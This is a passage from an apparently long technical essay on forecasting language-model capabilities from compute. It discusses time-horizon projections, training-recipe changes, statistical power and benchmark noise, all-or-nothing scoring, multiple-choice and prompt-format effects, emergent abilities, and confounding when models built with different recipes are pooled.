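$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

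If compute growth halved, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. The ratio in this formula comes from OpenAI's history between 2018 and 2025, not from the slope within the two families. The slope is evidence that the relationship is a power law, which allows a forecaster to apply the historical ratio to future years.

The researchers then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

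Two families are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. They also found signs that returns diminish as compute grows. When they allowed the slope to fall, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. A slight bend in the curve over the observed range can therefore move a forecast date by several years, even when a straight line fits well.

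The assumption about algorithms is just as important. It rules out AI systems speeding up research without a matching increase in compute. If that happened, progress could continue through a slowdown in compute, and the forecast dates would be too late.

### What happens when the recipe changes

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies that held the training recipe fixed, or nearly fixed. A forecast of AI in 2030 can't assume a fixed recipe, because developers will change their data and methods many times before then.

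GSM8K scores can depend heavily on the training recipe. In the Pythia family, the fitted floor for a single attempt was about 2, which implies that the pass rate would never exceed about 14% at any amount of training compute. The Delphi model scored 25.9% with 10²³ FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues' held-out models scored close to 60% with less than half of Delphi's compute, judging by the absolute and relative errors the paper reports. A tenth of their training text came from a collection of worked mathematics. The Pythia limit therefore applied to that recipe, and forecasters who extended it to language models in general would have been badly wrong.

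Krajewski and colleagues also trained models with the same setup on C4 web pages alone. Eight of the twelve benchmarks still rose well above chance, and the law fitted them well. On mathematics and code, the models stayed at chance, even though compute had a strong effect on mathematics with the other training text. This helps defenders explain away some no-trend results, but it also means that forecasters need to specify what the models will learn from, as well as how much compute they will use.

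Post-training adds to the problem because it can change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* accepts that simple power laws often hold in controlled settings but uses capability boundaries for mixed populations of models.

Defenders of the forecasts reasonably argue that developers mostly adopt a new training recipe because it works better, so a forecast that assumes today's recipe should tend to underestimate future capabilities. Cotra's forecast date was too late for this sort of reason. This argument supports the claim that capabilities will keep improving, but it gives only a latest date for a given capability, and even that depends on compute continuing to grow and suitable training text not running out.

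Some evidence suggests that prediction can work across training recipes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores from the records of many openly available models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. However, it needs a model's scores from early in training to predict its later ones, and those are available to a developer once a run is under way but not to someone forecasting the models of 2030.

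### What an average can hide

Critics object that an average can rise while one important ability does not, and that objection still applies. In an average of 17 tasks, a 20-point shortfall on one task lowers the result by only 1.2 points, so a forecaster could count the forecast as a success and still be wrong about the task that mattered.

For example, Krajewski and colleagues checked how well the score on each of the 57 academic subjects in MMLU tracked the overall score across their models. For sociology and high school psychology, the subject score accounted for about 99% of the variation in the overall score. For college chemistry it accounted for 40%, for global facts 24%, and for professional law none. Some of these models may still have been near chance on the harder subjects. But someone who wanted to know when a model would be useful to a lawyer would have learned very little from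 the rising average.

The natural remedy is to forecast the important task directly, and hints make this possible even when today's small models almost always fail at it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. But the method needs a benchmark with a checked, worked solution to every problem, and they expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve. A more immediate obstacle, they say, is that only one of the five model families they studied, Delphi, was built as a series of different-sized models with one data recipe, so they could not tell how much of their forecasting error came from the method and how much from the models.

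## Whether the test could have detected a trend

When researchers find no trend, either scores really stay level as compute grows or the test was too weak to detect a rise. They often report both cases as "no significant relationship", but only the first is evidence against a forecast. A flat result is a no-trend result precise enough to rule out any gain that would matter. Without that precision, researchers can conclude only that the test did not detect a trend.

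### Power and the error in a slope

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. A test with 20% power misses a real effect four times out of five, so a null result from it is only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

In a scaling test, the effect is the slope of the fitted line. The estimated slope will differ from the true one by luck, and its standard error is the typical size of that difference:

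$$SE(\text{slope}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

Here σ is the noise, the typical distance between a model's score and the true line. Each x is the base-10 logarithm of one model's compute, and x̄ is the average of these. Because the formula squares each model's distance from the average, models at the two ends of the range contribute most to the denominator, and a model exactly at the average contributes nothing.

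Suppose the true gain is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would be a steep and important trend. The models score around 50% on a 100-question test, so random variation in which questions are chosen gives each score a standard error of about 5 points. The models also differ in ways unrelated to compute, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If these two sources of noise are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(25 + 36), or 7.8 points per model.

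With five models spread evenly over one order of magnitude, the distances from the average are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.625, and the square root of that is 0.79. The standard error is therefore 7.8 / 0.79, or about 9.9 points, as large as the trend itself. Because the researchers would have only five scores to estimate both the slope and the noise, the slope would have to be more than three times its standard error to be statistically significant. This test would detect the trend about 11% of the time, and otherwise the researchers would report no trend.

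With twenty models spread over four orders of magnitude of compute, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the test would almost always detect the trend. The table shows which change helps most.

| Models | Range of compute | Questions | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One order of magnitude | 100 | 9.9 points |
| 5 | One order of magnitude | 10,000 | 7.6 points |
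| 20 | One order of magnitude | 100 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | Four orders of magnitude | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | Four orders of magnitude | 100 | 1.4 points |

Quadrupling the range of model scales cuts the error in the estimated trend by three quarters. Quadrupling the number of models cuts it by less than half, and using a hundred times as many questions cuts it by less than a quarter. The most damaging weakness in a scaling test is therefore usually range restriction, which means testing models too similar in scale to reveal a real trend. Comparisons of a single year's leading models are prone to this because their developers tend to use similar amounts of compute.

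A straight line may fit badly over a range as wide as four orders of magnitude, especially if the smallest models score no better than chance.

### Noise from the questions

The 5-point figure in the example comes from a standard formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points. Reducing it to half a point at the same score would take 10,000 questions.

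The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP therefore measured a model's score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would.

Models can also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured this by running nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The standard deviation between runs of the same model ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions. On a 30-question test, one lucky answer adds more than three points. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but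 not the noise from the choice of questions.

In most scaling tests, every model answers the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and barely changes the slope. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the question noise that affects the slope in the example falls from 5 points to 3.5, and the first test's standard error falls from 9.9 to 8.8. That improvement is too small to make the test adequate. Because shared questions reduce noise, Miller recommends comparing models question by question. He also advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions so that they can usually detect a three-point difference between two models.

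Published error bars aren't always reliable. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Many reports give no error bars. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating error bars, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

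### Noise from the training runs

If a developer trained the same model twice, the two copies would get slightly different scores, because training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed", and usually presents the text in a random order. An error bar based only on the number of questions does not include this variation.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores vary between training runs by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation across the ten models was generally much smaller than the 95% confidence interval from the questions. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so this comparison understates the variation between runs relative to the noise from the questions. The table divides their intervals by 1.96 to convert them to standard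 errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Noise from the questions | Noise from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

The choice of questions adds more noise to the scores than the seed does on the small tests, but on the large ones the seed can add as much or more, and adding questions would not reduce the noise from the seed.

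Other researchers have found more variation between runs. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained each of their one-billion-parameter models three times and found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks for some training texts. In the fine-tuning study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar.

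Scores also vary within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model's scores on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Across 30 tasks, the more a 13-billion-parameter model's score varied at the end of training, the further off a forecast of that score tended to be (a correlation of 0.65). They also found that adding questions brings diminishing returns on some benchmarks after the first thousand or so. The largest benchmark they tested, AutoBencher, has about 33,000 machine-written questions and was the noisiest from checkpoint to checkpoint, noisier even than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy.

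All of these figures except the fine-tuning result are well below the 6 points assumed in the example. Differences that large arise mainly when the models come from different developers with different training recipes. Within one model family, a test over a fairly narrow range of compute can detect a trend. If the noise between models is 1 point and the benchmark has 1,000 independent questions, five models spanning one order of magnitude of compute give a standard error of about 2.4 points on the estimated trend, and they would detect the 10-point trend about four times in five. A reader therefore can't judge a no-trend result from the number of models alone.

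### BoolQ in a narrow range and a wide one

Results on BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, illustrate the effect of range restriction. Lourie and colleagues found no BoolQ trend in the models from *DataDecide*, but they did find one in the models from Gadre and colleagues.

The *DataDecide* models that Lourie and colleagues used covered a narrower range of losses and sizes than Gadre and colleagues' models. The largest *DataDecide* model was 50 times the size of the smallest, while Gadre and colleagues' largest was more than 600 times the size of their smallest. Gadre and colleagues' largest model also took roughly eight times as much compute to train as the largest in *DataDecide*.

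BoolQ was also a poor choice of test for the smaller models. Magnusson and colleagues tested their models on ten benchmarks and describe BoolQ as the only one on which the models did not achieve "non-trivial performance". If models have barely begun to learn a task, even a precise test will show little improvement. Gadre and colleagues, by contrast, kept 17 tasks, including BoolQ, because at least one small model had scored well above chance on each.

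Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ as an example of a benchmark with little noise from its questions but a lot between checkpoints, which its number of questions does not reveal. They compared open models trained with about the same compute as their own 13-billion-parameter model. The gap between the best and worst of these on BoolQ was only 1.2 times the standard deviation of their own model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints, the lowest ratio of any single benchmark at that scale. Because the models all had similar compute, the ratio doesn't measure the effect of scale, but it does show how easily ordinary fluctuation could hide a modest trend. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces this noise. When the researchers did this for the small models used to forecast BoolQ performance, the forecast error fell from 4.1% to 2.5%, though they scored the probability of the right answer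 rather than the share of correct answers.

The trend on BoolQ therefore exists, but *DataDecide* did not detect it. It is less certain how much of the difference between the two projects' results comes from the range of losses, because the projects also used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples. Keeping only those of Gadre and colleagues' models that fall within the narrower band of losses would show directly whether the trend disappears, but Lourie and colleagues do not report such a check.

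Critics can still point out that a forecaster who had only the *DataDecide* models could not have used them to predict BoolQ scores, even if a trend exists. This is a reason to call the forecast unsupported, but it isn't evidence that scale doesn't help.

### The 2022 exchange about successive gains

People were already arguing about noise and range in 2022, in the comments on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* The post tested whether a task's gain from one increase in model size predicts its gain from the next, using published scores on dozens of tasks for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. If some tasks improve more with scale than others, those with large first gains should tend to have large second gains too.

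A task's gain from one model to the next did not predict its later gains. For Gopher, the gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters did not predict the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion, either on the tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, or on the separate subjects in MMLU. Gains within the Gopher family also did not predict further gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 billion to 540 billion, and results were similar on another 30 language tasks.

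**Gwern's objections.** Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied that noise would hide any pattern under this method, because chance affects both the choice of questions in each task and the training of each model. Gwern also argued that 62 tasks measured on a single pair of models are a sample of one, since dividing a test into more tasks does not add models. Gwern's last objection was that the models were too close in scale. Scaling trends show up over several orders of magnitude, so comparing two models one order of magnitude apart reveals little.

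Another reader pointed out that many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each model's score and up to 7 points for the gain from one model to another, which could easily hide real differences between subjects.

The author replied that noise should produce a negative correlation, not zero, because luck in the medium model's score raises one gain and lowers the other. If the scores were pure noise, the correlation would be −0.5. The author did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, whose scores were close to guessing, but not among the larger ones. Converting the percentages to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, did not change the Gopher result.

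This is a good reply, and it rules out pure noise as an explanation. It doesn't rule out a mixture. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true gains across tasks, and σ the noise in a single score. The expected correlation is then:

$$r = \frac{\tau^2 - \sigma^2}{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

Real differences between tasks push the correlation up and noise pushes it down. When τ and σ are equal, these effects cancel and the correlation is zero. The author considered this possibility but thought the effects were unlikely to cancel exactly every time.

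They do not have to cancel exactly to produce results near zero. With about 60 tasks, chance can easily make a measured correlation 0.25 too high or too low. By this formula, the true correlation lies between −0.25 and 0.25 whenever τ² is between 0.4 and 2 times σ². Since τ² can vary fivefold within that range, a run of results near zero is less of a coincidence than it seems, particularly when several of the comparisons share the same models.

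Several readers suggested that performance on each task follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and that different tasks rise at different model sizes. On this view, a task that improved sharply between the small and medium models has little left to gain, while one that has not yet improved may be about to. If most of a task's improvement happens within a single step between model sizes, the gain from the first step will poorly predict the gain from the second, even without noise.

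Nobody in the discussion established which explanation was right, and the data were too limited to do so. Each task had results for only a few model sizes, too few to trace an S-curve, and there were no repeated training runs from which to measure the noise. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, using a smaller model and more text, so comparing the two tested the effect of those changes, not the effect of more compute.

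The author tested whether past gains predict future gains and found correlations near zero. The post is sometimes read as evidence that scores do not follow scale, but a correlation between gains does not measure that. If every task gained exactly 10 points at every step, apart from some noise, scores would rise reliably with scale, yet the correlation between successive gains would be −0.5. The Gopher scores did rise, and the author reported a highly significant difference between the models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters. Because the scores are noisy, the near-zero correlations only weakly support the critics' claim that forecasters cannot tell which tasks will improve most.

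### What a flat result has to report

To show that a result is flat, researchers need to decide beforehand what size of slope would matter, then report the range of slopes the data allow, not just that the slope was "not significant". Statisticians call this an equivalence test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses one for a different purpose, to check whether a model's behaviour has changed, and fixes the bounds in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

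In a scaling test, the bound should come from the forecast. Suppose a forecast relies on a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and would fail if the true gain were under 5. If the twenty-model test in the earlier example gave a slope of 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to 3.5. The whole interval lies below 5, so the result is flat for that forecast and counts against it. If the five-model test gave a slope of zero, the interval would run from about −31 to 31, which is compatible with a trend three times as steep as the one the forecast relies on.

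The interval is only as accurate as the estimate of noise used to calculate it, so researchers should report how many independent questions the benchmark has, whether they repeated any training runs, and how much the models' training recipes differ. They should also report the range of compute and, where they can measure it, the range of loss. Even a precise flat result applies only within the range tested, since scores may start to rise in larger models.

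Researchers can also run the same models on a benchmark where scores are known to rise with scale. If scores rise there but not on the benchmark in question, the choice of models is unlikely to explain the missing trend. If scores rise on neither, the missing trend probably reflects the choice of models more than the task.

Few published no-trend results meet this standard. Lourie and colleagues classified their plots by eye instead of calculating an interval for each slope, so a reader can't tell how many of the nine tasks they classified as trendless are flat and how many are only noisy.

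## Whether the score or the prompt hides a trend

Even a precise test can miss real progress, because researchers never observe a model's ability directly. They give the model a prompt and score its answer, and either step can hide steady improvement.

### Ten steps, all or nothing

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table shows how five models would score on a 100-question test if each model's accuracy per step were ten percentage points higher than the previous model's.

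| Success per step | All ten steps right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | almost none |
| 90% | 35% | almost none |

The models improve by the same amount each time, but a tester with only the first three would see scores of about 0, 1 and 3 and probably report no trend. This is a floor effect, in which scores are too close to the minimum to show differences between models. Many tests use all-or-nothing scoring. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

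In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* used this arithmetic to challenge claims about emergent abilities, which small models lack and which appear suddenly at sizes nobody predicted. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when only fully correct answers got credit, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

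The family had only four sizes, which is few for judging whether a curve is smooth. The researchers also acknowledge that steps are not really independent. But the experiment shows that a model can be getting closer to the answer while its score stays near zero.

### Ceilings

Scores can also get stuck near the maximum. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a one-turn test would have shown little benefit from scale. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total right for much longer, although even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

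If every step has the same chance p of success, the longest task a model can complete half the time has this many steps:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises a single-step score by less than one percentage point but makes the task the model can complete about ten times as long. In practice, accuracy per step isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes as a task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier errors made new ones more likely, and that this happened in larger models too. The calculation therefore helps explain why short tests can understate progress, but it can't reliably predict how long a task a real model can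 complete.

Floors and ceilings also affect benchmarks with mid-range overall scores. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found that 17.3% of the problems were solved by all 31 of its models and 9.8% were solved by none. These problems cannot contribute to a trend. If a tenfold increase in compute raised scores on the other problems by 10 points, the overall score would rise by only about 7 points.

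### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the trend

Multiple-choice questions have no chain of steps, yet they can hide a trend too. Three of the researchers behind the 2023 paper investigated this with other colleagues. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the scoring of a question into four stages:

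1. The model gives the correct answer a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that it would write that text after the question.
2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability, out of all the text the model could write.
3. The tester divides it by the total probability of the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share among the options.
4. The model scores 1 if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 if it does not.

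They did this for five model families, with at most 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result of each stage tracked training compute across a family's models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change rank correlations, because it preserves the models' ranking. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% at the third stage and fell further at the fourth. Correlations weakened in the same order across most benchmarks and families.

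The third stage obscures the trend so much because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2%, and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The correct answer has half the total, so the model scores 1. A larger model gives the correct answer 10% and the wrong ones 15%, 3% and 2%, so it scores 0 even though the probability of the correct answer has risen fivefold. This can easily happen, because improving models often also learn which wrong answers are plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together with compute, but that for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

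Some of the drop in correlation at the fourth stage occurs because a score of 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely, even if a question switches cleanly from wrong to right. For example, if only the fifth of models with the most compute answer correctly, the rank correlation is about 0.69. This doesn't explain the larger drop at the third stage, where the score can still take any value between 0 and 1.

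These correlations are for single questions, while a benchmark score averages results over hundreds of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that shifts among wrong answers do not simply cancel in an average. But Krajewski and colleagues predicted average accuracy on several multiple-choice benchmarks to within a few points. These shifts make the trend noisier and harder to extrapolate, but they don't always hide it.

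### Forecasting a smoother quantity

If accuracy loses information, a forecaster can extrapolate a smoother measure and then convert it to accuracy. The pass-rate backtests that replaced compute with the probability of a correct solution were one attempt at this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is a newer one.

The proxy metrics come from showing a model an expert's worked solution and recording, at each token, what the model would have predicted next. The measures include how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, how uncertain the model is, and how confidently it predicts a wrong token. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the solution better than a weaker model does, so these metrics can show progress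 before accuracy starts to rise.

To test this, they used saved checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The table shows how far off the predictions were, in percentage points, for some of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | From the proxy metric | From loss | From compute |
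|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric more than halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which five. The test also covered only one model's training run, so it does not show that the method can predict a larger model's performance from smaller models. Patel and colleagues found no proxy metric that worked best on every benchmark, and they have not tested forecasts of accuracy on hard reasoning problems or AI agent tasks.

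Their other results are stronger evidence that accuracy can hide differences between small models. They tried to use models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training texts would produce the best one-billion-parameter model. With the best proxy metric, they got more than 85% of the pairwise comparisons right. They needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to predict as well from benchmark accuracy.

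### Answer formats and CommonsenseQA

The prompt can hide an ability before any scoring. Testers usually present a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model has to predict the right letter. In the cloze format, the tester puts each answer in turn after the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, points out that choosing a letter is not a natural task for a model trained only to predict text.

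A small model may know the answer to a multiple-choice question and still score no better than chance because it hasn't learned to answer with a letter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, says that before post-training, smaller models need the cloze format, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter, while larger ones can use letters. The testers try both formats on every model and keep the better score. This avoids chance-level scores caused by the letter format, but the resulting curve may combine scores from two different tasks.

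Answer format may explain the conflicting results on CommonsenseQA, where scores fluctuated in Gadre and colleagues' models but rose cleanly in those from *DataDecide*. Lourie and colleagues found that the two projects used different testing software. One package offered fewer answer options, which raises the score expected from guessing. The packages also differed in whether some tasks used answer letters or the cloze format.

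The case shows that an irregular curve can come from something other than the task. The answer format may not be the cause, because the model designs, prompts and worked examples also differed. Running one project's models on the other's test would help settle this. Forecasters need to choose a format before they see the results. If they try several and keep the one with the cleanest curve, that curve is weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

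### Telling large models to be brief

Prompts can also put large models at a disadvantage. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found that small models beat large ones on 115 of its problems, and suggested that writing too much led the large models into mistakes. To test this, it gave those problems to three small models and four large ones, first with the usual prompt and then with a word limit (50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension).

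With the word limit, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by about three points. That cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. The large models moved ahead by 8 points on the GSM8K problems and by 16 points on those from the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The word limit did not help on BoolQ, perhaps because its questions require combining information from several sentences.

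Changing the prompt clearly made a large difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study calls its estimate an upper bound, partly because it chose large models that were especially prone to the problem. It also chose questions because large models had done badly on them, so almost any new prompt might have brought some improvement. The study did not test a neutral rewording, which would have shown how much. The two reversals are based on only 13 questions from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU.

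The effect on a whole benchmark would be small, so it could hide a slight trend but not a steep one. A gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the problems raises the overall score by two points, assuming that brevity doesn't lower scores on the other problems.

### Gains that stay abrupt

Critics reply that a better score does not always reveal a smooth trend. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* itself does not rule out emergent abilities. It says only that many earlier claims of them may have come from the choice of score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objects to how that paper counted sudden jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, dividing the total rise of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. That is below the paper's threshold, although most people would call the last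 step a jump.

The more important evidence is that researchers still found abrupt changes when they used smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Another 28 smaller models never reached that loss, and their scores showed no trend on any of the four tests. For MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, they also plotted a smoother score, the probability of the correct answer, which stayed flat until about the same loss.

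Du and colleagues also explain why one popular smooth score, the Brier score, can mislead. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the truth, so lower is better. The 2023 paper had switched to it for Google's LaMDA models, and the sudden jumps disappeared. But on a four-option test, a model with no ability to pick the right answer averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on one option, and 0.75 if it spreads the probability evenly. The Brier score can therefore improve steadily while the model becomes less confident but no better at picking the right answer. In their experiments, the Brier score fell before the threshold but was still no better than the 0.75 from even guessing.

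This is good evidence that smoother scores don't always reveal a trend, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer's text might still have improved. Du and colleagues seem to have plotted the correct answer's share of the probability among the options, since they compare it with guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this share is only loosely related to compute.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) traces abrupt gains to luck in training. The team trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The split remained when the team replaced accuracy with a smooth measure of error. The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, even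 though a curve drawn from one run per size could jump, rise steadily or dip.

MMLU scores split similarly into a high and a low group when the last layer of a language model with 500 million parameters was reset and retrained 80 times. In this case, though, the low group scored near zero because its models had not learned to answer in the required format, so the result also shows how a prompt can hide knowledge.

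*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probability of a single correct token through training, which avoids the problem of wrong options. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in models that differed only in their random seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models. It happened as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the newly learned attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, they recovered most of the gain.

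These models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple, so it is unclear how much the finding applies to the abilities being forecast. If a harder task depends on many such skills, learned at different times, its score could still rise smoothly. But the finding makes it difficult to argue that abrupt gains are always an artefact of scoring.

### Predicting the score itself

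If a forecast of accuracy was wrong, an expected rise in log-likelihood doesn't make it right. Small errors in the smooth quantity can become large errors in the score, especially for long tasks. In the ten-step task, suppose the forecast is 90% success per step and the true figure is 95%. The forecast is only five points off per step, but the model completes 60% of the tasks, where the forecast implied 35%. With 100 steps, it completes 0.6%, where the forecast implied almost none, and a further rise to 99% per step would take it to 37%.

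For many uses, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters. A company that wants an AI agent to repair its software gains little if the agent gets only nine out of ten steps right.

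## Whether the right models were compared

A precise benchmark with fair scoring can show no trend even when extra compute helps. Models that differ in compute usually also differ in data and methods, and those differences can cancel out the effect of compute.

Suppose testers have scores for four models, two built with an older training recipe and two with a newer one:

| Recipe | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
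|---|---|---|---|
| Older | – | 50 | 60 |
| Newer | 60 | 70 | – |

Within each recipe, ten times the compute adds 10 points. Yet the average score is 60 at every level of compute, so a straight line through all four models has a slope of zero. At equal compute, the newer recipe adds 20 points, as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, but the models that use it had less compute.

With two recipes, the slope of the pooled line is:

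$$\text{pooled slope} = b + g\,\delta$$

Here b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute within a recipe, g is the gap between the recipes at equal compute, and δ is the change in the newer recipe's share of the models per tenfold increase in compute. In the example, that share falls from 100% to 50% to 0%, so δ is −0.5 and the pooled slope is 10 + 20 × (−0.5) = 0.

Pooling can also exaggerate a trend. If the newer models had used 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 80 and 90, δ would be +0.5 and the pooled slope would be 20, twice the true gain. Successive flagship models from one company tend to follow this pattern, because companies have raised compute and improved their recipes at the same time. Samples that mix older large models with recent small ones, as Hooker's comparisons do, are closer to the first case.

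The usual remedy is to give each recipe its own starting level and estimate one shared slope, as Whitfill and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen models. This requires several models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, which many samples lack.

### Training on the test task

Gaps as large as the one in the example do occur. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models (models before post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to each benchmark:

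$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

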